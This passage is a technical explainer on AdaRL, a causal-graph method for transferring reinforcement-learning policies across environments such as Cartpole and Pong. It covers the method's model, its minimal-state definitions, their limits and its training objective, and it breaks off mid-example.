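# AdaRL: Kun Zhang and colleagues' causal approach to transfer in reinforcement learning

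## What problem was AdaRL built to solve, and where did the idea come from?

AdaRL is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It lets an agent apply what it has learned in several versions of an environment to a new version, from which it has only a little data. Huang, Feng and colleagues presented the method in *AdaRL* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in April 2022. The method uses a causal model of the environment, an idea that the paper's first author, Biwei Huang, and last author, Kun Zhang, had developed earlier for problems outside reinforcement learning.

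Cartpole, a standard test problem, shows the difficulty. A pole is attached to a cart by a free-swinging joint, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In one of the AdaRL experiments, the agent trains under gravity settings of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, then has to balance the pole under a setting of 15 or 55. A tilted pole falls faster under stronger gravity, so a push that would have saved it at 10 may come too late at 55. Each version of the environment is a domain. The five training versions are the source domains, and the new one is the target domain.

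The agent's situation at a given moment is the state. In Cartpole it consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it knows of its situation. After each action the environment returns a reward, typically one point for every step on which the pole is still up. If the agent sees the full state, and the next state depends only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning*, write the agent's goal as finding the policy $\pi$ that maximises

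$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{H-1}r_H\big],$$

where $r_1$ is the reward for the first action, $r_2$ the reward for the second and so on, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that may happen when the agent follows $\pi$.

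An agent that plays from images has a harder task because a single picture shows the angle of the pole but no velocities, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Gravity is not visible either. A frame looks the same whether gravity is 10 or 55, so the agent can only infer the difference from how the pole moves. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) observe that adapting to any new task can also be seen as a POMDP, with the task itself as an unobserved part of the state.

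### Earlier approaches to transfer

The simplest approach is to pool the data from all source domains, train one policy and use it unchanged in the target, ignoring what varies between domains. The AdaRL paper grants that a single policy is enough when only the observations change. Noise in the image makes the state harder to read but does not change the best action in that state. Different gravity or a different reward can change the best action, and a policy that receives no information about gravity can only learn a compromise across its different values.

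Another option is to train again in the target domain, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a source policy. Huang, Feng and colleagues argue that learning the best policy separately in each domain wastes time and samples. Rakelly and colleagues note that conventional methods often need millions of interactions to learn a single task.

Meta-learning methods make it easier to adapt to a new task by training models to adapt. The best-known of them, MAML, finds initial network weights from which one or a few gradient steps produce a good model for a new task. Those steps still change the entire network using only a few data points, and Zintgraf and colleagues argue that this makes MAML prone to overfitting. Their own method, CAVIA, splits the parameters into shared weights and a set of context parameters that enter the network as extra inputs. In a new task, the context parameters start at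 zero, the agent collects some experience, and a gradient step updates only those parameters. The set can be very small. When they fitted sine curves, the mean squared error fell from 0.84 with one context parameter to 0.21 with two, and was still 0.19 with fifty. They also warned that some common benchmarks require little adaptation, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a method adapts well.

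PEARL, by Rakelly and colleagues, adapts to a new task without any gradient steps. An encoder network takes recorded transitions (state, action, reward and next state) and outputs a probability distribution over a context vector $z$. The agent samples a value of $z$ as a guess about which task it faces, acts on it for a whole episode, then adds the new experience to the record and updates the distribution. On six continuous-control problems, PEARL used 20 to 100 times less training data than earlier meta-learning methods. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still describes it as a landmark and a frequently used benchmark.

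Like these two methods, AdaRL keeps most of its parameters fixed in the target domain and estimates a few numbers there. Huang, Feng and colleagues write in the abstract that "further policy optimization is avoided", but PEARL also leaves its policy weights unchanged at that stage. The main difference is that they consider it inefficient and needlessly complex to let every function of the environment change arbitrarily, and want to find out first where the change lies. PEARL's $z$ has no entries marked as belonging to the dynamics or the reward, whereas AdaRL keeps separate change factors for the dynamics, the observations and the reward, and uses a causal graph to record which variables each factor affects.

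### Causal graphs and sparse change

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences. In reinforcement learning the graph extends over time, with arrows running from the state and action at one step to the state and reward at the next, and the same pattern repeats at every step. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. The graph divides the joint distribution of the variables $V_1,\dots,V_m$ into one factor for each variable:

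$$P(V_1,\dots,V_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(V_i\mid PA_i),$$

where $PA_i$ stands for the parents of $V_i$. Each factor is a mechanism, a description of how one variable responds to its direct causes.

Two assumptions connect such a graph to data. One is the causal Markov condition, which *Predicting Causal Relationships from Biological Data* explains as every variable being independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Given the full current state of the cart and pole and the current push, for example, earlier states add no information about the next one. In general, one can read independences off the graph by checking which paths between two variables are open, a criterion called d-separation. Conditioning on the middle variable closes a path of the form $A \to B \to C$ or $A \leftarrow B \to C$. In a path $A \to B \leftarrow C$, the middle variable is called a collider, and it blocks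 the path unless one conditions on it or on one of its effects. Gravity and a randomly chosen push are independent, for example, but both affect whether the pole falls. Someone who knows that the pole fell despite a sensible push has reason to suspect strong gravity.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. It fails when influences cancel out. For example, cold weather cools a room but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the two effects balance exactly, the indoor temperature looks unrelated to the weather, even though an arrow connects them in the graph. Without faithfulness, a statistical test that finds no dependence does not justify deleting an arrow.

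AdaRL also assumes that a small change in a distribution usually affects only some of the causal factors, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. In Cartpole, for example, changing gravity alters the equations that update the two velocities, but not how velocity turns into position or how the simulator draws the picture.

The choice of factors affects how much of a model changes between settings. Suppose that a disease causes a symptom in 90 percent of sick people, and that 10 percent of healthy people also have the symptom. In one town 10 percent of people are sick, and in another 50 percent. If the model is factored in the causal order, disease first and symptom second, only the share of sick people differs between the towns. In the reverse order, all three numbers differ: the share of people with the symptom rises from 18 to 50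 percent, the chance that someone with the symptom is sick rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the chance for someone without it rises from about 1 to 10 percent. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) concludes that a causal model needs only partial adjustment after a shift, while a non-causal one needs fine-tuning as a whole.

The hypothesis is still an assumption about what environments are usually like. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it into a statistical model as a prior that favours small probabilities of change. AdaRL would lose much of its advantage in a new environment where most of the mechanisms were different.

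### Zhang's earlier work on changing distributions

Zhang is a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, with an affiliation in machine learning. According to his university profile, *Kun Zhang*, he works on causal discovery, which means inferring causal relations from data, and on transfer learning from a causal point of view. In January 2022 he also took up a visiting post at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In an interview on MBZUAI's site, *Exciting year ahead for Zhang in Abu Dhabi* (2022), he said that advanced machine learning problems often involve changes in the distribution, and he called a causal view "essential" for understanding and using those changes.

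In his lecture slides, *A Causal Perspective of Learning under Heterogeneity*, Zhang (2023) bases that view on the principle that the process that generates a cause is "independent" of the process that generates the effect from it. You can't infer how often the disease produces the symptom from how common the disease is. The reverse factors lack this independence, and they all changed together in the example of the two towns.

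Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this asymmetry into a method in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020 with Huang and Zhang as equal first authors. The paper begins with a problem caused by pooling data. If $V_2 = 0.3V_1 + E$ in one data set and $V_2 = 0.7V_1 + E$ in another, with noise $E$ independent of $V_1$, a single line fitted to the merged data leaves errors that depend on $V_1$. Methods that infer the direction of causation from independent noise then fail.

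To fix this, they add the domain index, $C$, as one more variable. The procedure starts with a link between every pair of variables, including $C$. It deletes the link between a variable and $C$ if the two are independent given some set of the other variables. It then deletes the link between two ordinary variables if they are independent given some set of the others, which may include $C$. Any variable still linked to $C$ has a mechanism that differs between domains. In Cartpole with the full state visible, the procedure should keep the links between $C$ and the velocities and delete those between $C$ and the positions. A later step compresses the changes into a low-dimensional "driving force".

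Huang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the procedure finds exactly the right links between the ordinary variables. The proof assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and unbiased sampling, and it allows hidden common causes only if they stay constant within a domain. AdaRL uses this theorem to prove that the graph can be recovered from data, with the domain index in the same role. Because the theorem is about observed variables, AdaRL's proof applies to an agent that sees the full state but not to one that sees only images.

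The other forerunner deals with prediction. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference with Huang among its authors, consider a classifier that has labelled examples from several source domains and only unlabelled ones from the target. They add variables $\theta$ to the graph, each constant within a domain and free to differ between domains, so that the domains differ in the values of $\theta$ and in nothing else. To predict a label $y$ from features $x$ in the target, they average over the values of $\theta$ that the target's unlabelled data $\mathbf{x}^{\tau}$ make plausible:

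$$P(y\mid \mathbf{x}^{\tau})=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid \mathbf{x}^{\tau})\,d\theta .$$

Most of the graph can then be ignored, because only the mechanisms of the label and its direct effects need adapting, no matter how many other things have changed. AdaRL simplifies the problem in the same way, with future reward in place of the label.

Zhang and colleagues note that their graph need not be the causal one. For example, if patients go to different clinics depending on how severe their symptoms are, symptoms vary between clinics while the chance of disease given the symptoms stays the same. The graph that best describes this change has an arrow from symptom to disease, even though the disease causes the symptom. The reversed arrow does not harm prediction, but it shows that a method can transfer successfully without having found the true causes. In AdaRL, the order of time determines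 the direction of the arrows, which rules out this reversal, although a hidden common cause could still produce an arrow where there is no direct influence.

### The two papers of 2022

AdaRL adds to this earlier work an agent that acts, a reward that unfolds over time, and states that the agent may have to infer from images. The paper is by Biwei Huang, Fan Feng, Chaochao Lu, Sara Magliacane and Kun Zhang. Zhang's MBZUAI faculty page lists it as a spotlight paper at ICLR 2022.

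The companion paper, *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), dates from 12 October 2021 in its first version and was published in final form at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Baltimore in July 2022. Huang and Lu are equal first authors, and Zhang is again last, after Liu Leqi, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, Clark Glymour and Bernhard Schölkopf. The paper studies a single environment whose rules stay the same, rather than changes between domains. Its opening example is a pedestrian at a crossing, who sees the street in detail but needs only one binary fact, the colour of the traffic light, to decide when to walk.

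## Which parts of an environment does a policy need to know?

AdaRL's answer rests on a model of how an environment produces what the agent sees and earns. For a latent state with $d$ components, $s_t=(s_{1,t},\dots,s_{d,t})$, Huang and colleagues describe domain $k$ by three equations:

$$s_{i,t}=f_i\big(c_i^{s\to s}\odot s_{t-1},\; c_i^{a\to s}\,a_{t-1},\; c_i^{\theta\to s}\odot\theta_k^{s},\; \epsilon_{i,t}^{s}\big),\qquad i=1,\dots,d$$

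$$o_t=g\big(c^{s\to o}\odot s_t,\; c^{\theta\to o}\,\theta_k^{o},\; \epsilon_t^{o}\big)$$

$$r_t=h\big(c^{s\to r}\odot s_{t-1},\; c^{a\to r}\,a_{t-1},\; c^{\theta\to r}\,\theta_k^{r},\; \epsilon_t^{r}\big)$$

The first equation describes how each component of the state depends on the previous state and action. The second generates the observation $o_t$, such as an image, from the current state, and the third generates the reward $r_t$ from the previous state and action. The $\epsilon$ terms are random noise, drawn anew at every step. When the agent sees the state directly, the second equation isn't needed and the model describes an MDP.

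Every $c$ is a mask, a set of zeros and ones. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero in the mask removes the matching variable from the function. In Cartpole, the equation for the cart's position has ones for the cart's position and velocity and zeros for the pole's angle and angular velocity. The entry for the action is also zero, because a push changes the velocity first and the position only one step later.

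The change factors for dynamics, observations and reward, $\theta_k=(\theta_k^s,\theta_k^o,\theta_k^r)$, play the same role as the $\theta$ variables in Zhang's earlier work on prediction. Domains differ only in the values of these factors. Gravity in Cartpole would be an entry of $\theta_k^s$, with a one in the mask for each of the two velocities. Because all domains share one set of masks, an arrow that exists in only one domain still needs a one in the shared masks, and $\theta_k$ switches it off in the other domains.

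Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, extend the model to change factors that vary over time. They note that a change factor can cancel an arrow but cannot add one that the masks lack. For example, if the track in the target domain has a hump, the cart's velocity depends on its position. If the track was flat in every source domain, the masks may have no arrow from position to velocity, and then no value of $\theta_k$ can express the change.

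### Tracing the arrows back from the reward

AdaRL defines what a policy needs as if the masks were known, though it has to learn them from data. A state component belongs to the compact set $s_t^{min}$ if it has an arrow to the next reward or to the next value of a component already in the set. A change factor belongs to $\theta_k^{min}$ if it acts on the reward or on a component in $s_t^{min}$. Feng and colleagues state the same rule without recursion, keeping a variable if a chain of arrows leads from it to a present or future reward.

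Suppose an agent plays a game in which it earns points according to a ball's position. Let $s_1$ be the ball's velocity, $s_2$ its position, and $s_3$ the position of some clouds in the background. The domains differ in gravity, the speed of the clouds and the brightness of the picture.

| Variable | Has an arrow to | Needed by the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2$, ball position | reward, image, next $s_2$ | yes, directly |
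| $s_1$, ball velocity | next $s_1$, next $s_2$ | yes, through $s_2$ |
| $s_3$, clouds | image, next $s_3$ | no |
| gravity | $s_1$ | yes, through $s_1$ |
| cloud speed | $s_3$ | no |
| brightness | image | no |

The search begins at the reward and finds $s_2$, then $s_1$, which influences $s_2$, and then gravity, which influences $s_1$. It stops there because no other variable in the table has an arrow to any of these three. In Cartpole, the same search keeps the whole state. The reward ends when the pole tips too far or the cart leaves the track, so angle and position affect the reward directly, and the two velocities affect it through them. Any reduction in what the Cartpole policy needs to know must therefore come from the change factors.

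The paper's introductory example is the video game Pong, with domains that differ in how the picture is rotated and how much white noise it has. Only the rotation enters $\theta_k^{min}$. The noise level affects only the image, so the policy does not receive it.

That result depends on how one describes the state. Huang and colleagues count rotation as a change in the dynamics, which makes sense if the state records the ball's position on the screen, because the ball then moves in a different direction in each domain. If the state instead recorded the ball's position relative to the court, rotation would change only the image, and the definition would discard rotation along with the noise. The definition can only sort variables after a person or a learning algorithm has chosen how to describe the state.

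For a single environment, *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* uses the same recursive rule and the same three equations without the $\theta$ terms. Its action-sufficient state representation (ASR) is therefore the same as $s_t^{min}$.

A recent paper from the same line of work, *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses a narrower rule. It keeps only the direct causes of the reward and the direct causes of those. Taken literally, this rule can leave out a variable the policy needs. Suppose a signal $s_0$ and the action are each $+1$ or $-1$, and their product becomes the next value of $s_1$. One step later $s_2$ copies $s_1$, and the reward equals $s_2$. The best action always matches $s_0$, but the narrower rule goes back only as far as $s_1$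 and leaves out $s_0$. The older definition goes back one step further and keeps it. In practice the paper's method learns a mask that only approximates the formal set, so this flaw in the definition doesn't count against the results.

### Two statistical tests for the same set

Both papers have a Proposition 1, and both versions make the same claim: under the Markov condition and faithfulness, the set is minimal and sufficient for learning a policy. Each paper also links the set to a pattern that one could look for in data. Write $R_{t+1}$ for the discounted sum of all rewards from the next step on. In AdaRL, a component belongs to the set exactly when

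$$s_{i,t}\not\perp a_t \mid R_{t+1},\tilde s_t\quad\text{for every subset }\tilde s_t\text{ of the other components,}$$

where $\not\perp$ means "depends on". At first sight this is odd, since the proof assumes that the agent acts at random, and random actions depend on nothing. The dependence comes from the future reward, which is a collider. Imagine a car that stops or goes at random at a traffic light. Over all trials the colour of the light has no relation to the action. Among the trials that ended with a high reward, red goes with stopping and green with going. The colour of a nearby house shows no such pattern.

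Conditioning on the reward is essential here. *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022) examines methods that learn a representation by predicting which action led from one state to a later one. Such a method can discard the traffic light, because the car has no influence on the light and the light's colour does not help to identify the action. In a video game where the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit, a representation trained this way also recorded the fruit's position poorly, and agents using it learned more slowly and ended with lower scores.

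The ICML paper relates each component to the reward instead:

$$s_{i,t}\not\perp R_{t+1}\mid a_{t-1},a_t,s_{t-1}^{ASR}.$$

A component belongs to the ASR if it still carries information about future reward when the last two actions and the previous ASR are known. For data from a random policy, the ICML paper also gives a criterion based on the action. This criterion is close to AdaRL's, and both papers explain it by the dependence that selecting on the reward creates.

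The two tests fail under different conditions. In an environment with no randomness, such as standard Cartpole, the previous ASR and action completely determine the current ASR. Once the ICML test conditions on them, the current ASR has no remaining variation for the reward to depend on, so the test would reject every component. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases. AdaRL's test avoids this problem because it does not condition on the previous step.

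Data from an agent that does not act at random can mislead both tests. If a driver brakes at billboards, this creates a link between billboards and actions that does not come from the reward, which misleads AdaRL's test. The billboard also affects future reward through the driver's later braking, which the ICML test does not fully account for because it holds only the last two actions fixed. Either test could then keep the billboard, although a good driver would ignore it.

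### How far the graph proves the proposition

One half of the proposition has a short proof when the agent knows the state. By construction, every direct cause of the reward is in the set, and so is every direct cause of a component in the set. The discarded variables therefore add nothing to a prediction of the next reward or the next value of the set:

$$P\big(s_{t+1}^{min},r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta_k\big)=P\big(s_{t+1}^{min},r_{t+1}\mid s_t^{min},a_t,\theta_k^{min}\big).$$

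In each domain, the retained components form a smaller MDP with the same rewards, so an optimal policy for the smaller MDP is also optimal for the full problem. This argument assumes only the Markov condition.

The papers give a longer argument based on statistical tests, which requires faithfulness. AdaRL's proof shows that if a chain of arrows leads from $s_{i,t}$ to a future reward, conditioning on $R_{t+1}$ connects $s_{i,t}$ with the action. No other component at time $t$ can block this connection, because the model has no arrows between components within a single step. For a change factor, conditioning on the current state blocks the factor's influence through that state, but the factor acts again at the next step, so a connection remains. Conversely, a variable with no chain of arrows to the reward shows no dependence on a random action.

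This shows that the tests select exactly the variables with a path to the reward. The last step is to conclude that a policy needs all of them. Huang and colleagues assert without argument that every component that depends on the action in this sense is necessary for policy learning. According to the ICML proof, its test likewise "implies" a minimal and sufficient set. Neither proof compares the best policy with and without a given component.

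### Where "minimal" fails

A simple reward shows that the last step does not hold in general. Let

$$r_{t+1}=s_{1,t}\,a_t+s_{2,t},$$

where the action is 0 or 1, $s_1$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and neither component is affected by the action or by the other component. The best action is 1 when $s_1$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The value of $s_2$ raises or lowers the reward of both actions equally, so the agent can ignore it. The definition keeps $s_2$ all the same because it has an arrow to the reward.

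AdaRL's test also keeps $s_2$. Suppose the game lasts one step, $s_1$ is $+1$, and fair coin flips determine both $s_2$ (0 or 1) and the action. A reward of 1 means either that the action was 1 and $s_2$ was 0, or that the action was 0 and $s_2$ was 1. Among trials with that reward, knowing $s_2$ is therefore enough to determine the action, but this dependence doesn't affect which action the agent should take.

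Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a general result that covers this example. It applies when the agent cannot influence some variables, such as customer demand in a mobile phone network, and the reward is the sum of two parts, one of which depends only on those variables. The value of a state then splits into the same two parts, and any policy that is best for the part the agent can influence is also best overall. Removing the other part also lowers their bound on the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy, unless the two parts tend to offset each other strongly enough.

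However, Dietterich and colleagues remove the reward term together with the variable. An agent that ignored $s_2$ but still received the full reward would see its reward vary for no apparent reason, which could impair its learning. $s_2$ also belongs in the set under a stricter standard. Rakelly calls a representation sufficient if it can represent the optimal Q-function, which gives the expected future reward of each action in each state. That function depends on $s_2$ even though the ranking of the actions does not. AdaRL learns its policy through a Q-function, so this standard suits it better than the phrase "minimal for policy learning" suggests.

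Even so, the set can be too large by the stricter standard too. A component that changes only the reward's spread around its average has an arrow to the reward and passes the tests, but it doesn't change the expected reward or the best action.

The change factors raise the same problem. If $\theta_k^r$ is a positive number that multiplies every reward in domain $k$, all domains have the same best policy, yet the definition keeps $\theta_k^r$. A similar case arises in one group of the paper's Pong experiments with changing rewards, where a hit earns $\alpha d/L$. Here $d$ is the distance between where the ball hits the paddle and the paddle's centre, $L$ is half the paddle's length, and $\alpha$ varies between domains. The agent does not need to know $\alpha$ if it is positive and scales every reward in the game. But if the penalty for losing a point stays fixed, $\alpha$ affects how much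 risk is worth taking for an off-centre hit, so the agent does need to know it. The graph is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on its arrows cannot distinguish them.

Giving the policy more information about the environment than it needs does not make it worse in principle, but it adds inputs. In a new domain, it may also require data to estimate a parameter that has no effect on the policy's decisions.

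### Where "sufficient" fails

A set that is too small is a more serious fault, and it can occur when the agent has to infer the state. The proof of Proposition 1 treats $s_t$ as directly available to the policy, but in a POMDP the agent has only its observations. Kaelbling (1998) explains that knowing the most probable state is not generally enough to choose an action, because the agent must take its own uncertainty into account. The belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the world, is sufficient.

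In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or listen first, and listening indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. The best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. If the reliability of listening falls to 0.65, the agent should wait for a lead of five. An agent that kept the old rule would open a door when it was only 78 percent sure, instead of 97 percent. The two versions differ only in how noisy the observations are. In AdaRL's terms, this is a change in $\theta_k^o$, which the definition never includes.

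Giving the policy the belief state, which already reflects the noise, helps but does not remove the need to know the noise level. Suppose that opening the safe door earns a reward of 10 and ends the game, opening the tiger's door earns −100, and listening earns −1. An agent that is 93 percent sure which door is safe gains 2.3 on average by opening it immediately. If listening is perfectly reliable, the agent can listen first and gain 9. If listening is useless, it should open the door without listening. The best action differs even though the belief is the same, because the noise level determines how much the agent can still learn.

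State components can matter for the same reason. A lamp that affects only the image has no path to the reward, so the definition excludes it. But an agent that needs light to find its way has to know whether the lamp is on before pressing the switch.

At each step, AdaRL infers a probability distribution over $s_t^{min}$, draws one sample from it and passes that sample to the policy. The policy therefore does not receive a belief state. If the sampled value is "left", it looks the same whether the agent was nearly certain or close to guessing. A learned state vector may encode some information about the agent's confidence, but the definition of $s_t^{min}$ does not ensure this.

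A change in the observations may therefore change the best policy if the agent can no longer read the state reliably. Different colours in Pong probably don't cause this problem, but heavy noise might. An agent that is unsure where the ball is may do better to keep the paddle near the centre than to commit to one guess.

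## How does AdaRL learn its model and adjust to a new environment?

AdaRL learns the masks and change factors from recordings of play in the source domains, then trains one policy that takes the change factors as input. In a new environment, it estimates the change factors and leaves everything else unchanged.

### From random play to a policy

The recordings come from an agent that acts at random. For Cartpole, Huang and colleagues collect 10,000 trials of 40 steps in each source domain. They fit a single model to all the source domains, with a separate $\theta_k$ for each.

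The user has to set the sizes of the latent state and the change factor in advance. For Cartpole, the latent state has 20 components, although the physical state consists of four numbers, and the change factor has one. For Pong, the change factor has one component for changes in image size or noise, two for rotation and three for colour. These choices reflect knowledge of what varies between the domains, which a user facing an unfamiliar environment may not have.

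With the model fitted, AdaRL traces the arrows back from the reward to select $s_t^{min}$ and $\theta_k^{min}$. The agent then returns to the source domains to learn a Q-function. At each step AdaRL infers the state from what the agent has seen so far, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random exploration. Each stored transition includes the change factors of its domain. Training reduces the average of

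$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a',\theta_j^{min})-Q(s,a,\theta_j^{min})\Big)^2$$

over transitions from all source domains $j$. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the selected state components before and after the action, and $Q'$ is a copy of the network that supplies the training target. Because $\theta_j^{min}$ is an input, the same network can favour an early push under strong gravity and a later one under weak gravity. But it sees only as many values of the change factor as there are source domains, which in Cartpole means five. For any other gravity, the policy depends on how well the network interpolates or extrapolates.

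In the target domain, AdaRL records a few trials and looks for the $\theta$ that makes the fixed model fit them best. A simplified example shows why a few may be enough. Suppose the model has learned that, apart from the effect of the push, a tilt of $\varphi$ changes the pole's angular velocity by $\theta\sin\varphi$ per step, plus noise. If $x_i$ is the sine of the tilt at step $i$ and $y_i$ the observed change, the least-squares estimate is

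$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The data are used to estimate one number, $\theta$, instead of the thousands of weights in a network. How much each step helps depends on the pole's tilt. A step at 12 degrees provides about four times as much information about $\theta$ as a step at 6 degrees, and a step with the pole upright provides none.

AdaRL does not check whether any value of $\theta$ fits the target domain well. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) add this check in a successor method, CSR, presented in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*. Like AdaRL, CSR first adjusts only $\theta$. If the prediction error then stays above the final error on the first source task, CSR adds new state components and continues training the policy.

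### What each part of the objective does

AdaRL fits its model with a network called MiSS-VAE (Multi-model Structured Sequential Variational Auto-Encoder). A variational auto-encoder has an encoder, which turns an observation into a probability distribution over latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the observation from a sample of those variables. AdaRL's encoder has a memory of earlier images, rewards and actions, so it can infer velocity, which a single frame doesn't show.

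The paper's text describes the domain index as an input to the encoder, but a new domain would have an index the encoder had never seen. The pseudo-code avoids this problem by feeding in the change factors instead.

Training maximises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L^{rec}+\mathcal L^{pred}-\mathcal L^{KL}-\mathcal L^{reg}.$$

The reconstruction term $\mathcal L^{rec}$ is the log-probability of the current image and the next reward, given the inferred state. It makes the latent state keep whatever is visible, including clouds that the policy will not use.

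The prediction term $\mathcal L^{pred}$ does the same for the next image and the reward after it, so the state must also contain information about what comes next. As written, this term leaves out the action taken between the two images, so it can only predict an average over the possible actions. The model has to learn the effect of a particular action elsewhere.

It learns that effect through the KL term. Leaving out its weight and the sum over steps and domains, the term is

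$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},y_{1:t},a_{1:t-1};\theta_k)\,\big\|\,p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1};\theta_k^s,C)\big),$$

where $y_{1:t}$ stands for the images and rewards up to time $t$, and $C$ for the masks. The encoder's distribution $q$ takes the current image into account. The transition model's distribution $p$ uses only the previous state, the action and the change factors. The KL divergence measures how far the two differ, and is zero when they agree. Penalising it trains the transition model to predict the inferred states, and pushes the encoder towards states that are predictable.

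The last term, $\mathcal L^{reg}$, penalises the sum of the absolute values of the mask entries, which are adjusted during training. Training keeps an arrow if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so a weak but real influence may be removed. The same term penalises differences between the $\theta_k$ of different domains, which makes the model less likely to represent random variation as a change in the environment.

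### What the companion paper adds

*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* uses a similar network, SS-VAE, for a single environment. Its main addition is a term based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. SS-VAE maximises

$$I\big(s_t^{ASR};R_{t+1}\mid a_{t-1},a_t,s_{t-1}^{ASR}\big)-I\big(s_t^{C};R_{t+1}\mid a_{t-1},a_t,s_{t-1}^{ASR}\big),$$

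where $s_t^C$ contains the components outside the ASR. This pushes information about future reward into the ASR and out of the rest. A further penalty discourages disagreement between the components that the network selects in this way and those with a chain of arrows to the reward.

In practice, the selection also depends on tuning. In the video game VizDoom, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept 21 of the 32 components because that number gave the best results. When they left out the sparsity penalties in a car-racing game, the estimated graph was very dense.

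The implementation differs from the formula in one respect. The KL divergence is hard to compute for the mixtures of Gaussians that the network uses, so the ICML paper compares the inferred state with a standard normal distribution instead. A separate term trains the transition model to predict the inferred states.

The fitted model can also supply training data for the policy. After each real step, the model-based version runs 20 rounds of updates on imagined outcomes, using the model to predict the next ASR and reward from stored states and actions. This needs less interaction with the environment but passes the model's errors on to the policy. AdaRL's published algorithm trains its policy on real transitions from the source domains.

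### Can the data determine the graph?

AdaRL's Theorem 1 applies the earlier theorem on causal discovery to the variables at two neighbouring steps. It shows that unlimited data determine all the masks if the agent sees the full state and the Markov condition and faithfulness hold. To guarantee finding every changed mechanism, one must also assume that a variable whose mechanism changes stays dependent on the domain index whatever other variables one conditions on.

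The theorem covers which arrows exist, but not the values of $\theta_k$. Its proof also relies on independence tests, whereas MiSS-VAE finds the masks by gradient descent. Huang and colleagues do not prove that the two methods arrive at the same graph.

Standard Cartpole violates the faithfulness assumption because it has no randomness. The cart's old velocity influences its new position, so the graph should contain an arrow from one to the other. But the pole's angle and angular velocity, the push and the domain determine how much the cart's velocity changes during the step, so the old velocity can be calculated from these and the new velocity. Once a test conditions on them, the old velocity has no variation left, and the test wrongly removes the arrow. MiSS-VAE may still find the arrow, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

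When the agent sees only images, Proposition A1 in AdaRL's appendix locates some changes from observed quantities alone. Here $k$ is the domain index.

| Pattern in the data | Conclusion in Proposition A1 |
|---|---|
| $o_t$ independent of $k$ | no change in the observation function or in the dynamics of components that affect the image |
| $o_t$ independent of $k$; $a_t$ depends on $k$ given $r_{t+1}$ | only the reward function changes |
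| $a_t$ independent of $k$ given $r_{t+1}$ | no change in the reward function or in the dynamics of $s_t^{min}$ |
| $a_t$ independent of $k$ given $r_{t+1}$; $o_t$ depends on $k$ | a change in the observation function, or in a visible component outside $s_t^{min}$ |

If both the images and the actions show a dependence on $k$, AdaRL includes all three kinds of change factor.

The conclusions in the last two rows hold only if the action directly affects the next reward. Suppose the reward depends only on a ball's current position, and an action affects only later positions. A random action is then independent of the domain, even given the next reward, so the test finds independence even if gravity differs between the domains. Conditioning on all future reward, as the test for $s_t^{min}$ does, would fix this. In these cases, AdaRL's procedure keeps the change factor for the dynamics but drops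 the one for the reward, so it can miss a change in the reward function.

### Why a rotation matters

Proposition 2 in the ICML paper covers hidden states when all the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian. It assumes that the image and reward together have at least as many dimensions as the state, and that no direction of the state is lost in the observations or the dynamics. It also assumes that the actions are random and independent over time, the state is stationary, and the noise in the dynamics has unit variance. Under these conditions, the data determine the model up to an orthogonal transformation, or a rotation or reflection of the hidden state. Cartpole from images does not meet these conditions, since pixels are not linear functions of the pole's angle and random pushes soon make the pole fall.

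Even where the conditions hold, the remaining freedom can change which components seem necessary. Take two components that evolve separately, with a reward that depends only on the first:

$$s_{1,t}=0.9\,s_{1,t-1}+\eta_{1,t},\qquad s_{2,t}=0.5\,s_{2,t-1}+\eta_{2,t},\qquad r_{t+1}=s_{1,t}.$$

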